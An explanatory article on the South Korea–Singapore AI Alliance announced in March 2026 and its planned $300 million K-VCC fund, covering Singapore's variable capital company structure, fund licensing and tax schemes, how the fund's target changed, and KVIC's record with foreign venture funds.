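# The South Korea–Singapore AI Alliance and Its $300 Million Fund

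## What was announced in Singapore on 2 March 2026

The Korea-Singapore AI Alliance is a planned network of government agencies, industry associations, companies and universities from South Korea and Singapore that intend to work together on artificial intelligence (AI). South Korean President Lee Jae Myung announced it in Singapore on 2 March 2026, during a state visit. In the same speech, Lee promised a South Korean government investment fund in Singapore, with a target of $300 million by 2030, and a joint research programme from 2027. The fund's working name is K-VCC. VCC stands for variable capital company, a type of company that Singapore created in 2020 solely for investment funds.

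On the same day, companies and institutions from the two countries signed seven cooperation agreements on AI, and the two governments agreed to work towards a framework for AI cooperation. Different bodies run the initiatives announced that day, only some have a budget, and most were still plans on 2 March, though news reports often described them as a single AI deal.

### The state visit and the talks with Lawrence Wong

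Lee stayed in Singapore from 1 to 3 March and then went on to the Philippines. Singapore's Prime Minister, Lawrence Wong, had visited South Korea four months earlier, in November 2025. The two countries were marking 50 years of diplomatic ties and used the occasion to raise their relations to a Strategic Partnership. On the first day of his visit, Lee told Korean residents of Singapore that he wanted to broaden cooperation in AI, renewable energy and defence, according to The Korea Times' *Lee expresses hope to expand AI, energy cooperation with Singapore* (2026).

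The official programme began on Monday 2 March with a ceremonial welcome and a call on President Tharman Shanmugaratnam. Lee told Tharman there was much to learn from Singapore's real estate policies and proposed closer work on AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee on State Visit to Singapore*. Kendall's *Korea and Singapore Forge AI Partnership* reports that the talks with Wong started just after 10 a.m. and lasted 80 minutes, 20 more than planned. AI was a central theme of the talks, which also covered trade, nuclear energy, defence technology, North Korea and the Middle East.

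After the talks, the two leaders announced negotiations to upgrade their countries' free trade agreement, in force since 2006, and watched officials exchange five memoranda of understanding. A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a written statement that the parties intend to cooperate. Unlike a contract, it usually can't be enforced in court. Officials and companies like MOUs because they can sign one quickly and settle the money and obligations later.

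The annex to *State Visit of the President of the Republic of Korea* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the five MOUs, which cover science and technology, AI and digital technology for public safety, intellectual property, satellite data on the environment, and civil nuclear energy. Only the public safety MOU is specifically about AI. Neither the fund nor the AI Alliance is on the list.

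In *PM Lawrence Wong at the Joint Press Conference* (2026), Wong said the two leaders would "work towards a bilateral framework for specific areas of AI collaboration". They signed no general agreement on AI. Lee's office said the leaders had agreed to pursue an "AI Cooperation Framework", its name for the same plan, in a release that Diplomacy Journal published in translation as *President Lee and PM Wong Chart New Course for Korea-Singapore Strategic Partnership*.

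### Lee's speech at the AI Connect Summit

Lee announced the fund and the alliance in the afternoon at the Korea-Singapore AI Connect Summit, a meeting of officials, companies and researchers at the Shangri-La Hotel. Singapore's foreign minister thanked South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT for hosting the summit (Balakrishnan, 2026, *Remarks by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan*), while Digital Today, a South Korean technology news site, lists the Ministry of SMEs and Startups as a co-host. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon, SMEs minister Han Seong-sook and foreign minister Cho Hyun came with Lee.

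Lee acknowledged that the United States and China dominate the AI industry. Lokmat Times' *S. Korea to work with Singapore* (2026), which reprints a report from the South Korean news agency Yonhap, quotes him as confident that South Korea and Singapore "can lead in specific areas", such as AI for manufacturing, if they set clear goals and fill each other's gaps. He wanted the two countries to move beyond exchanging technology to a "strategic industrial partnership".

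Lee said that by 2030 South Korea would establish in Singapore what The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Jaemyung* renders in English as a "global mother fund worth 300 million US dollars". "Mother fund" is a literal translation of the Korean term for a fund that invests in other funds. Lee said it would help AI companies from both countries expand abroad. He also pledged support, from 2027, for researchers from the two countries to develop AI that would "solve humanity's grand challenges". He said the AI Alliance "is being launched today" and that he hoped it would become a starting point for companies, universities and startups to share knowledge and resources.

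The two South Korean ministries described the alliance more cautiously. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea and Singapore Establish AI Cooperation Framework*, they announced the same day that the two countries "will promote the establishment" of the alliance, starting with the agencies, associations, companies and universities that attended the event. Published accounts of the announcement mention no budget, secretariat or list of members. The ministries' version is the safer guide to the alliance's status on 2 March, when it had a name, a purpose and some likely participants.

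Balakrishnan, who spoke for Singapore, called the summit "a meaningful step in the right direction". He suggested that the two countries work on trusted supply chains for AI, common standards, and systems that function across borders. He did not mention the fund or the alliance. Lee also left both out of his post about the day, which South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs republished as *한-싱가포르, 미래를 향해 함께 나아갑니다* (2026; roughly, "Korea and Singapore, moving towards the future together"). He listed the trade negotiations first among the results and described the AI summit as a meeting with young talent.

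Han, whose ministry is responsible for the fund, spent part of the day looking for partners. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Minister Han Sungsook Discusses Venture and Startup Cooperation in Singapore*, she met Lee Chuan Teck, chairman of Enterprise Singapore, a government agency that helps companies grow, and explored joint investment with foreign venture capital firms.

### The parts of the initiative

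The ministries' announcement and the leaders' statements together contain five undertakings. The agencies involved include Korea Venture Investment Corporation (KVIC), the state body that manages South Korea's public money for venture funds, and the Institute for Information & Communications Technology Planning & Evaluation (IITP), which plans and funds South Korean research in digital technology. IITP's partner is AI Singapore (AISG), Singapore's national AI programme.

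| Part | Responsible body | Money | Date promised | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-VCC, the fund | Ministry of SMEs and Startups, through KVIC | Target of $300 million | Set-up in the second half of 2026, full size by 2030 | Planned investment company under Singapore law |
| Joint research programme | Ministry of Science and ICT; IITP and AISG plan the projects | 50 billion won ($34.2 million) over five years | Planning in 2026, start in 2027 | South Korean government programme |
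| AI Alliance | Agencies, associations, companies and universities of both countries | None announced | None announced | Cooperation network without a treaty |
| Seven AI agreements | The companies and institutions that signed them | None announced | Signed on 2 March 2026 | MOUs |
| AI Cooperation Framework | The two governments | None announced | None announced | Shared intention to work towards one |

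The 50 billion won in the table is a research budget that the South Korean government plans to spend, at an average of 10 billion won (just under $7 million) a year. The science ministry will give priority to work with Singapore but could also fund projects with other countries, so Singapore's share could be smaller than the total. The $300 million is nearly nine times as large, but it is the size that the SME ministry hopes its fund will reach. The ministry set that target in dollars, so its value in won changes with the exchange rate. It was worth about 438 billion won in March and about 414 billion in late August, when Money Today (2026) reported on the fund's progress.

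The two governments list five MOUs from the day, and the South Korean ministries list seven AI agreements. The MOU on AI for public safety appears in both, so the two lists contain eleven different MOUs. Its signatories are HTX, the Home Team Science and Technology Agency, which develops technology for Singapore's police and other public safety bodies, and NIPA, South Korea's National IT Industry Promotion Agency. The other six AI agreements cover university research, self-driving vehicles and computing infrastructure.

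### How a venture fund raises and spends money

K-VCC is to be a venture capital fund. Venture capital is money that investors put into young companies in return for a share of ownership. These companies are usually too new and too risky for a bank loan. Many fail, and the investors count on a few large successes to cover the losses. They earn their return when another company buys the startup or when the startup sells its shares on a stock exchange, which often takes most of a decade.

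Investors rarely do this company by company. They pool their money in a fund, and a professional manager, called the general partner, chooses the companies. The investors are called limited partners and normally have no say in those choices. They may be pension funds, banks, companies, rich families or governments. "Limited" refers to their liability. A limited partner can lose the money it put in but is not liable for the fund's debts beyond that.

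A limited partner signs a commitment, which is a promise to pay up to a certain amount when the fund's manager asks for it. If a pension fund commits $10 million, the manager might call for $2 million in the first year, after finding the first few companies worth backing, and the rest over the next three or four years. People in the industry would call the pension fund a $10 million investor from the start, although most of the money is still in its own accounts. A fund's target is the total that the organisers hope, before investors have committed, to raise in commitments. The fund may miss that target.

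The manager of a fund of funds invests in other venture funds as a limited partner, and the managers of those funds choose the companies. Governments like this arrangement because officials do not have to pick startups and each fund also brings in money from other investors. South Korea's government actively uses funds of funds, according to Chambers' legal guide *Venture Capital 2025* (2025).

KVIC already invests abroad in this way. For one round in the second half of 2025, it offered 76.8 billion won to funds under foreign managers and expected those funds to exceed 200 billion won in total (The Asia Business Daily, *Korea Venture Investment Corp. Announces 2025 Second Half Global Fund Investment Program*, 2025). Other investors would supply more than 123 billion won of that. The managers had to invest at least as much in South Korean companies as they received from KVIC, and could invest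 the rest elsewhere. The headline total for such a programme is much larger than what the government pays, and does not show how much of the money is public.

### Common misreadings of the news

The $300 million was a target for 2030. It did not exist as cash on 2 March 2026, and nobody announced that investors had committed it. Published accounts of the ministries' announcement do not divide the sum between the South Korean state and other investors. The fund did not yet exist. KVIC's Singapore subsidiary, which is to manage it, received its full licence from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the financial regulator, only on 20 August, and Money Today reported that K-VCC had still to be set up. The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of SMEs and Startups Establishes Local Corporation in Singapore* shows that the SME ministry had earlier planned the same fund with a target of $200 million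 by 2026.

The ministry wanted to open the fund in the second half of 2026 and then enlarge it in stages. A delay in opening and a failure to reach full size would therefore be separate setbacks, several years apart. Kendall and the Yonhap report instead described a plan to establish the fund by 2030, and Lee's sentence is easily read the same way.

The SME ministry described K-VCC as the South Korean government's first fund of this kind overseas. The fund will be legally based in Singapore, but the official statements from the day record no promise of Singaporean public money. Singaporean investors could still join as limited partners, but the two governments did not agree to share the cost. Several outlets nevertheless described the fund as a joint venture of the two states, including Tech Jacks Solutions in the headline *South Korea and Singapore Target $300M Joint AI Fund by 2030* and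 New Kerala in *S. Korea, Singapore Launch $300M AI Fund to Challenge US-China Dominance*. The governments also agreed to pursue an AI Cooperation Framework, which Tech Jacks Solutions incorrectly reported as already signed.

"AI fund" is also too narrow a name, because the ministry wants to invest in both AI and deep tech startups. Deep tech is a loose term for companies that build on new science or engineering, in fields such as robotics, new materials and biotechnology. The ministry also expects the fund to connect international investors with startups from elsewhere in Asia.

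The $300 million fund is a venture fund, which buys shares in companies, aiming to sell them at a profit. Researchers who want to work with colleagues in the other country would look instead to the science ministry's separate 50 billion won programme. *Asst Prof Gun Kim on the Importance of Civil Engineering* (2026), from the Singaporean university NTU, correctly says that Seoul pledged the fund but gives its purpose as supporting "joint AI development".

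AINews International's *Korea-Singapore AI Alliance Signals New Race for AI Leadership in Asia* (2026) twice wrongly places the fund in Seoul. The error obscures the project's purpose, because the SME ministry chose Singapore as a financial centre from which South Korean startups could reach foreign investors. The Yonhap report gives the correct location but spells out K-VCC as "Korea Venture Capital Corporation", which sounds like a new state company and is easy to confuse with KVIC, the existing one.

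## How the fund is built and how far it has got

KVIC's Singapore subsidiary, KVIC Asia, is to set up and manage K-VCC, the company that will hold the investors' money. The South Korean government has chosen the fund's legal form and manager but has not announced how much it will invest.

### From a commitment to a startup and back

Under the SME ministry's outline, KVIC Asia will act as general partner, set up a VCC, bring in investors from around the world and create sub-funds, according to Money Today's *Ministry of SMEs and Startups to Raise $300 Million Venture Fund*. Each sub-fund is a part of the VCC with its own investors, assets and debts.

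Lawyers call a company built this way an umbrella VCC. Investors put their money into a sub-fund rather than the umbrella itself, as the Singapore law firm Shook Lin & Bok explains in Chambers' *Alternative Funds 2025* (2025). The sub-fund holds the assets bought with their money. The $300 million target would therefore be a total across sub-funds. KVIC Asia could reach it with one large sub-fund or with several small ones opened years apart. Opening several over time would fit the ministry's plan to enlarge the fund in stages.

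Suppose a Singaporean insurer commits $10 million to a K-VCC sub-fund for robotics. It signs a subscription agreement, and some months later KVIC Asia calls for the first $2 million and issues the insurer shares in the sub-fund. KVIC Asia invests this money, along with other investors' money, in a venture fund in Seoul, whose manager buys a stake in a startup that makes robotic hands. Six years later, a Japanese manufacturer buys the startup. The manager in Seoul collects the fund's part of the price, keeps a fee and a share of the profit, and pays the rest to the fund's investors, including the K-VCC sub-fund. KVIC Asia deducts whatever it charges and pays the rest to the sub-fund's shareholders, including the insurer.

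The insurer has now paid fees to two managers, which is the usual drawback of a fund of funds. The ministry has not announced what KVIC Asia will charge.

KVIC Asia could also skip the venture fund in Seoul and buy shares in startups directly. The ministry's descriptions fit either approach. "Mother fund" suggests a fund of funds, but the ministry first presented K-VCC, in October 2024, as a platform for South Korean venture firms to set up global funds at low cost. In April 2025 it planned for South Korean venture firms and foreign capital to take part as 하위펀드 (lower-level funds), according to Venture Square's *한국벤처투자 “K-글로벌모펀드, 2026년까지 2억 달러 펀드 조성 목표*. The term could refer to compartments inside the VCC or to separate funds in which the VCC invests.

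The difference matters to a foreign investor. If the ministry means compartments, a venture firm from Seoul could raise foreign money through K-VCC without building its own fund company in Singapore, and the investor would know from the start which firm would pick the startups. If it means separate funds, the investor would have to trust KVIC Asia to choose good managers. KVIC chooses managers in South Korea, and it may want to offer both structures.

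"General partner" is a loose term here, because a VCC is a company, with shareholders and a board instead of partners. Investors hold participating shares, which entitle them to the returns. The manager, or a related company, usually holds separate management shares. The board formally controls the VCC and normally delegates investment decisions to the manager under a written agreement. KVIC Asia will do a general partner's job, but K-VCC's directors will have their own legal duties.

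### What the VCC form offers investors

A VCC is an ordinary choice for a new fund in Singapore. The Asia Business Daily reported that 565 fund managers there were running 1,029 VCCs by April 2025. Before 2020, many managers in Singapore used partnerships or companies registered in the Cayman Islands, but Chambers describes a significant shift towards VCCs since then.

One attraction is that the Variable Capital Companies Act requires directors to keep each sub-fund's assets and debts separate from those of the others. A unit trust, an older structure, can also have sub-funds, but only a contract separates them.

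A hypothetical example shows how the separation between sub-funds limits losses. Suppose K-VCC has reached its full size with three sub-funds: $150 million for AI software, $100 million for robotics and $50 million for biotechnology. The biotechnology sub-fund borrows $8 million from a bank to complete a purchase. Its startups then all fail, leaving it with $2 million in cash, no other assets and the whole loan to repay. The bank recovers $2 million and loses $6 million, and the biotechnology investors lose their $50 million. Investors in the other two sub-funds lose nothing, because the bank has no claim on those sub-funds' assets.

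If all the money had been in one ordinary company, the bank could have claimed its missing $6 million from the $250 million meant for AI software and robotics. The investors who put in that $250 million would have lost 2.4% of it because of a failure in a field they had chosen to avoid.

The legal separation between the sub-funds protects each one from the others' debts, but from little else. All three would still depend on KVIC Asia as their manager, so poor management would hurt them all. A court outside Singapore might also decline to respect the separation. That risk is remote for most funds, but it is greater for K-VCC if it holds much of its wealth in South Korean companies.

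A VCC can also return money to its investors more easily than an ordinary company. Company law normally restricts payments to shareholders out of capital, to protect creditors. Suppose a sub-fund buys two stakes for $4 million each, then sells one for $5 million while the other becomes worthless. An ordinary company with that $3 million loss would have no profit to distribute and would need a formal procedure to hand back the $5 million. A VCC can pay the money out because those restrictions do not apply to it. Venture investors care about this because failures often show up years before successes.

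The public can't inspect a VCC's register of shareholders. Money Today cites this privacy as one reason the form appeals to global investors. The drawback for a government fund is that South Korean taxpayers won't be able to look up who is investing alongside the state. The offering document, which sets out the fund's strategy, fees, risks and conflicts of interest, also normally stays private. The public will therefore depend heavily on the ministry and KVIC to publish information about K-VCC.

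Then there is tax. A VCC is liable for Singapore's 17% corporate income tax, but MAS can grant it an exemption under one of two schemes, known by their sections of the Income Tax Act as 13O and 13U. EY's *Establishing a Singapore fund manager* sets out the terms:

| Condition | Section 13O | Section 13U |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum fund size | S$5 million | S$50 million |
| Investment professionals at the manager | Two | Three |
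| Minimum local spending a year | From S$200,000 | From S$200,000 |
| Restrictions on investors | Yes, with a financial penalty in some cases | None |

A qualifying fund pays no Singapore tax on income and gains from most financial assets. This exemption could be valuable to K-VCC. Singapore does not usually tax capital gains, but since January 2024 it has treated gains on foreign assets, such as shares in a South Korean startup, as taxable income when a fund receives them in Singapore, unless the fund has enough real activity there or meets another exception. Tax at the full rate on a $50 million gain would be $8.5 million.

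The required local spending rises to S$300,000 a year once a fund reaches S$250 million. K-VCC would pass that threshold before reaching its US$300 million target, but the cost is trivial for a fund of that size. The tax schemes currently run until 31 December 2029, a year before the target date, although Singapore's parliament has extended them before. The ministry has promoted the tax benefits of a VCC but has not specified which scheme K-VCC would use.

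### What the licence covers

Every VCC must appoint a regulated manager, usually a company with a capital markets services licence for fund management from MAS. KVIC Asia received provisional approval in July 2026 and full approval on 20 August. Money Today reports that no overseas authority had previously approved KVIC as an asset manager.

MAS has approved KVIC Asia as a fit company to manage money in Singapore, but it has not endorsed K-VCC as an investment. MAS does not license or approve funds that take money only from professional and wealthy investors, although a manager may have to notify it before offering one.

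EY lists three versions of the licence. The lightest is for venture capital managers, who need two full-time employees in Singapore but no minimum capital. They must put at least 80% of the money committed to them into companies no more than ten years old. A manager whose fund mainly buys stakes in other funds might struggle to meet that rule. The standard version, for managers serving professional and wealthy investors, requires base capital of S$250,000, two full-time employees with at least five years' experience, regular audits and quarterly reports to MAS. The strictest version is for managers who also sell to the general public.

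As Money Today reported the announcement, the ministry did not specify which version KVIC Asia holds. Ordinary savers will be able to invest in K-VCC only if KVIC Asia holds the retail version, which a venture fund manager would have little reason to want.

### How the target moved

The ministry announced the fund on 2 October 2024, before the alliance existed and eight months before Lee took office, as part of a plan to enlarge South Korea's venture market. Foreign investors supplied only about 2% of the money in that market, according to WowTale's *South Korea Unveils Bold Plan to Raise $12B in Venture Investments* (2024). The ministry wanted to raise foreign investment from 200 billion won in 2023 to about 1 trillion won in 2027. It planned to do this partly through K-VCC, which had a target of $200 million by 2027, and would consider similar funds in the Middle East and the US state of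 Delaware, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Venture Investment Scale to Reach 16 Trillion Won by 2027*.

KVIC already had an office in Singapore that looked after its investments in foreign funds and helped South Korean startups find customers and investors. In April 2025 it added a local company, which later became KVIC Asia. The ministry now hoped to launch the fund in the second quarter of 2026 and to have the full $200 million by the end of that year.

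The larger target came with a national strategy in December 2025. WowTale's *Korea Targets 50 Unicorns, 10K AI Startups by 2030* (2025) lists the strategy's main aims for 2030 as 10,000 AI and deep tech startups, 50 companies worth at least $1 billion each, and 40 trillion won of venture investment a year. The article doesn't mention K-VCC, but the ministry said in August 2026 that the $300 million target came from this strategy. Lee's pledge in Singapore on 2 March 2026 therefore repeated a target that was less than three months old.

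| Date of announcement | Target size | Target year | Expected launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $200 million | 2027 | Not reported |
| April 2025 | $200 million | 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
| December 2025 | $300 million | 2030 | Not reported |
| March 2026 | $300 million | 2030 | Second half of 2026 |
| August 2026 | $300 million | 2030 | Second half of 2026 |

The target grew by half, and the deadline moved to 2030, four years later than the date given in April 2025. Under the earlier timetable, KVIC Asia would have had at most nine months to raise the money after launching the fund. New managers often need longer than that to persuade their first investors, and KVIC Asia had no licence yet. The new deadline seems to correct a timetable that was too short as much as it allows for a larger fund.

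The launch also slipped slightly. By March 2026 the ministry had moved it from the second quarter to the second half of the year. The delay is weak evidence about the fund's prospects, since KVIC Asia could not have managed a VCC before MAS approved it. It is a good sign that the project has continued through a change of president, because a new government could easily have dropped its predecessor's unfinished plan for a fund abroad.

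### Where the fund stood in December 2026

The ministry's latest known update on the fund's progress came in late August, when it still had to register the VCC and create its sub-funds. It planned to establish K-VCC before the end of the year. Public reports do not show whether KVIC Asia has registered the company since then. The records of Singapore's Accounting and Corporate Regulatory Authority (ACRA) would show this, because every VCC must register with ACRA and each sub-fund gets its own number.

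Registration alone would be weak evidence of progress. It costs S$8,000, and according to Chambers, setting up a VCC takes between a few days and a few weeks, depending largely on how long the parties take to negotiate their agreements. KVIC Asia could create K-VCC in the last week of December and meet the ministry's deadline without any outside investors. A better sign of progress would be a first close, the point at which a manager has enough signed commitments to start investing.

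The ministry has not named any investor in its known announcements. Minister Han looked for some in March. She met the local managers of South Korean banks and the head of the Korea Investment Corporation's Singapore office, and presented K-VCC to venture investors from Singapore, Indonesia and Vietnam, The Asia Business Daily reported. The Korea Investment Corporation, which manages part of South Korea's foreign reserves, would be a natural source of money. The ministry reported discussions at these meetings but no commitments.

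Public money for K-VCC would most likely come through the Korea Fund of Funds, the domestic pool that KVIC manages. The pool committed 1.3 trillion won to venture funds in 2025, and the ministry planned to raise that to 1.6 trillion in 2026, according to Venture Square's *중기부, 2026년 모태펀드 출자 전략 논의…AI·딥테크 투자 확대*. The ministry's whole budget for 2026 was 16.5 trillion won, according to WowTale's *South Korea Approves Record $11.3B Budget for SMEs and Startups in 2026* (2025).

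For 2027 the ministry requested 1.3 trillion won for the fund of funds, a record according to 이데일리's *중기부 내년 예산 18.1조 ‘역대 최대’…모두의창업 2만명·모태펀드 1.3조* (2026). A plan a year earlier was for 1.6 trillion won, but the two figures probably measure different things. The 2027 request is for new money from the budget, while KVIC can also commit money returned from older investments. 성 (2026) reports in *중기부 예산 18조 첫 돌파…모태펀드 1.3조·R&D 2.6조 '성장 베팅'* that the ministry restructured 3.3 trillion won of other spending to make room for the fund of funds, research and AI.

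On 2 December 2026 the National Assembly passed a ministry budget of 18.29 trillion won, about 214 billion more than the government had requested, according to *중기부 "3대 메가프로젝트 소외 해결"...내년 예산 18.3조 국회 통과* (방, 2026). The budget totals for 2026 and 2027 do not show how much, if any, is for K-VCC.

That sum is the most important missing number. If the South Korean state supplies $50 million, KVIC Asia has to find $250 million elsewhere, but if the state supplies $250 million, the fund can come close to its target with hardly any foreign investment. South Korea could afford the full $300 million, which is roughly a third of what the ministry requested for the fund of funds for 2027 alone. But a K-VCC funded entirely by the state would not serve its purpose, which from the beginning has been to attract money from other investors.

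### Whose startups the fund is for

The ministry has described the beneficiaries in two ways, neither of which includes Singaporean startups. In October 2024 it said it wanted to draw foreign capital into South Korea's venture market and help the country's venture firms raise money abroad. In April 2025 it repeated both aims and added that the subsidiary would help South Korean startups expand in Asia.

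During the state visit in March 2026, Han pledged that K-VCC would support promising AI and deep tech startups "from both countries", and Lee made a similar promise in his speech. In Money Today's account of the August announcement, the ministry did not mention AI or Singaporean startups. It wanted to make it easy for global venture investors to put money into South Korean startups and to give the country's own venture firms more opportunities overseas. *싱가포르 'K-글로벌' 벤처펀드 시동...중기부, 2030년까지 3억달러 조성* (오, 2026) likewise describes a fund based in Singapore that will invest in South Korean companies.

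The March wording is the exception, and it comes from a visit during which South Korea had good reason to stress what Singapore would gain. The texts from before and after the visit are a better guide to the fund's main purpose, which is to finance South Korean startups with foreign money. They do not rule out investment in Singaporean companies. First Vice Minister Noh Yong-seok said in August that he wanted the fund to become a core platform for venture investment in Asia. An umbrella VCC could easily have one sub-fund for South Korean startups and another for the wider region.

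The investment mandate in KVIC Asia's agreement with the VCC will determine what the manager may buy. Lee's promise to Singapore has no legal force on this point. KVIC usually requires foreign managers that take its money to invest a minimum amount in South Korean companies, and it could write a similar rule into K-VCC's mandate. It could also reserve a share for Singaporean startups, but the ministry has announced no such quota. These agreements are normally private, so outsiders may have to judge the fund's purpose from the first companies it backs.

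## Whether public money can draw in foreign investors

South Korean startups are not short of money in 2026. Venture capital investment reached $6.6 billion in the first half of the year, 54% more than a year earlier (Lee Yeon-woo, 2026, *Deep tech rises in Korea's venture market*, in The Korea Times). Foreign investors, whose contacts help young companies sell abroad or find a foreign buyer, are much scarcer. The SME ministry hopes K-VCC will attract them, but some critics see public money as part of the problem.

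Lim Jung-wook, a former deputy minister of SMEs and startups, now heads the industry body Startup Alliance Korea. "Government money is strong, but global capital and [mergers and acquisitions] are still missing," Lim told American venture investors in Seoul in September 2026. Lim argued that heavy reliance on state money makes private investors take fewer risks and gives startups less reason to expand abroad.

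### How much the market depends on the state

Sixty percent of South Korean companies that raised venture capital had a state-supported investor in their first funding round, according to Seunghyup Lee's 2023 Korea Development Institute presentation, *Venture Capital Market in Korea*. The figure was 23% in Singapore, 13% in the United States and 9% in Israel.

Public bodies supplied 31% of the money in new South Korean venture funds and foreign investors supplied 2%, according to Seunghyup Lee's breakdown. But funds with at least some public money accounted for 59% of the total raised in 2022. Managers who accept even a modest sum from the state also accept its conditions, so public policy influences more money than the state provides.

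This dependence has been falling. Funds without any public money accounted for 20% of the total in 2018 and 41% in 2022. In 2025 private investors supplied about 80% of the 14.3 trillion won that new funds raised, according to the law firm Shin & Kim in Chambers' *Venture Capital 2026* (2026). The firm sees the market moving away from over-reliance on government. But pension funds and companies led the growth, and private money is not necessarily foreign, so Lim's complaint about missing global capital still stands.

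The evidence that state money discourages risk is more mixed. Early-stage companies' share of new venture investment fell from 29.6% in 2022 to 14.1% in the latest figures in The Asia Business Daily's *Share of Early-Stage Investment Halved in Three Years*. An executive at a mid-sized venture firm told the newspaper that many managers invest just enough in a fund's official purpose to meet their quota, then put the rest into mature startups that could go public within three or four years. Kim Hyunyeol of the Korea Institute of Finance added that officials have to consider fairness when they allocate a budget, which makes it hard to bet heavily on one promising field.

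Quotas can also push managers into bad investments. South Korean law sets minimum investment ratios for venture funds, including those that take no state money. The lawyer Narae Lee (2024) argues in *Lessons from government-driven VC investments in Korea* that some firms back weaker startups to meet these ratios and avoid penalties.

None of this proves that public money caused the fall in early-stage investment. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and investors in many countries retreated to safer companies. Public money may even have softened the downturn. After the peak in late 2021, the South Korean venture market shrank by 43% and the American one by 56.3%, according to The Asia Business Daily. Two countries are too few to settle the question, but the comparison is a reason not to blame the state for all of investors' caution.

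### KVIC's record with foreign funds

Since 2013, KVIC has run a programme that invests in foreign-run venture funds and requires them to invest a minimum amount in South Korean companies. During the state visit in March 2026, the ministry said the programme had produced 19 funds worth $1.8 billion in Singapore and Southeast Asia, The Asia Business Daily reported.

The $1.8 billion is the full size of the funds, and the ministry did not say how much of it came from KVIC. In one earlier selection, KVIC committed 28.6 billion won to funds run by Vertex and Cento, both from Singapore, and Do Ventures from Vietnam. Those funds were expected to raise at least 253 billion won, so KVIC's share would be at most about 11%. If that share were typical, KVIC would have put about $200 million into the 19 funds.

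The Asia Business Daily reported that selection, along with the programme's earlier record worldwide, in *Korea Venture Investment Selects 10 Overseas VC Funds Through Global Fund*. The startup news site KoreaTechDesk reported the figures for the 2025 selection.

| Part of the programme | KVIC's commitment | Total size of the funds | South Korean companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 funds, up to 2021 | 377.6 billion won | 3.36 trillion won | 719.4 billion won invested in 367 companies |
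| 13 managers chosen in mid-2025 | 170 billion won | 2.4 trillion won | At least 270 billion won required |

Up to 2021, the funds were almost nine times as large as KVIC's commitment. South Korean companies received about 21% of the total, or 1.9 times what KVIC had put in. This is well above the minimum the rules required, so foreign managers seem to have found additional South Korean companies worth backing, although some would surely have invested in the country anyway.

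By August 2025 the programme had grown to 74 funds, and 654 South Korean companies had received 1.3 trillion won, according to The Asia Business Daily. That article puts the funds' total at 7.43 trillion won, but KoreaTechDesk and *"Fund of Funds Invests 76.8 Billion Won"…Global Fund Investment Program Launched* (2025), which covers the same KVIC announcement, put it at 12.3 trillion. South Korean companies received between 11% and 17% of the money, depending on which total is right.

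The programme has not always grown with the market. Investment in South Korea by foreign venture firms' global funds fell from 117.3 billion won in 2019 to 109.4 billion in 2020 and 80.4 billion in 2021, according to a South Korean government plan from November 2022. Yet South Korean startups attracted record sums at home in 2021, when the country's main type of venture fund invested 7.7 trillion won.

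KVIC has still had some large successes, including Rebellions, which designs AI chips, and Moloco, an advertising technology company. Moloco has South Korean founders but its headquarters are in California. Investors and officials are still debating the criteria for counting such companies as South Korean, as The Asia Business Daily's *Globalizing the Venture Ecosystem Requires Improved Criteria and Systems for Overseas Startups* shows. Loose criteria would make KVIC's investment rule easier to meet, but less of the money would reach companies that employ people in South Korea.

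### The 2026 terms and a $10 million commitment

For 2026, KVIC offered foreign managers about 150 billion won, a little over $100 million. They must invest at least 1 or 1.5 times KVIC's commitment in South Korean companies and raise matching money from non-Korean investors. Without the matching rule, a foreign manager could fill a fund with South Korean money and bring in hardly any new capital.

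Suppose KVIC commits $10 million to a venture firm in Singapore, which raises another $30 million from investors outside South Korea. The ministry can then cite a $40 million fund, but leaving fees aside, the manager has to invest only $10 million of it in South Korean companies under the lower requirement, or $15 million under the higher one. The manager can invest the rest in startups elsewhere, such as in Jakarta or San Francisco.

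Investors in the fund share each investment in proportion to what they put in, and KVIC put in $10 million, a quarter of the total. When the manager invests $10 million in South Korean startups, $7.5 million of it comes from foreign investors. But $7.5 million of KVIC's money goes to startups elsewhere, so the country gains no capital overall. Under the higher requirement of $15 million, $11.25 million of foreign money comes in and $6.25 million of KVIC's money goes out, for a net gain of $5 million.

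The lower requirement may still be worthwhile. A Singaporean manager with a stake in a South Korean startup has a reason to introduce it to customers in Southeast Asia, and KVIC's portfolio becomes less dependent on one economy. But these benefits come from better connections, and the fund's headline size doesn't measure them.

### What different ratios would mean for K-VCC

The ministry has not said how much outside money K-VCC must raise for each dollar from the state, and the terms for K-VCC may differ from those for foreign funds. The table applies four possible ratios to the $300 million target, using the two investment requirements from 2026. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

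| Outside money per state dollar | State pays | Others pay | Minimum in South Korean companies at 1 times | Minimum at 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 225 |
| $2 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 150 |
| $4 | 60 | 240 | 60 | 90 |
| $8 | 33 | 267 | 33 | 50 |

The last row is close to KVIC's record up to 2021, when its foreign funds held $7.90 of other money for each dollar from KVIC. Under KVIC's usual rule, the manager would have to invest only $33 million to $50 million of the $300 million in South Korean companies, even though this row looks like the best deal for taxpayers. Because the rule ties that minimum to the state's contribution, a fund that attracts more outside money has to invest a smaller share in South Korean companies. If the ministry wants K-VCC mainly to finance South Korean startups, it will need a different rule, such as a fixed percentage of the whole fund.

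K-VCC is also unlikely to raise $8 of outside money per state dollar soon. In the existing programme, KVIC joins funds whose managers already have a track record and investors of their own. Vertex, for example, could probably have raised most of its fund without KVIC. But KVIC Asia, as K-VCC's manager, has no results to show investors yet.

The ministry's 2026 budget plan set aside 130 billion won ($91 million) to mobilise 1 trillion won through foreign venture firms and the Singapore fund together, according to WowTale's *Korea Commits $1.5B to Fund-of-Funds, Targeting $3B in Total Venture Capital* (2026). That would mean about $6.70 from others for each dollar from the state. The article gives a target of 200 billion won (about $140 million) by 2027 for the Singapore fund alone. This may be a first stage towards $300 million by 2030, or an older target that the ministry had not yet updated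 in its budget documents.

In South Korea, the state usually pays a larger share. Venture Square reported that the Korea Fund of Funds committed 1.3 trillion won in 2025 to venture funds totalling 3.3 trillion won, so other investors supplied about $1.50 for each dollar from the state. If investors treated K-VCC like a domestic fund, the state would have to supply about $118 million of the $300 million.

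### What economists have found

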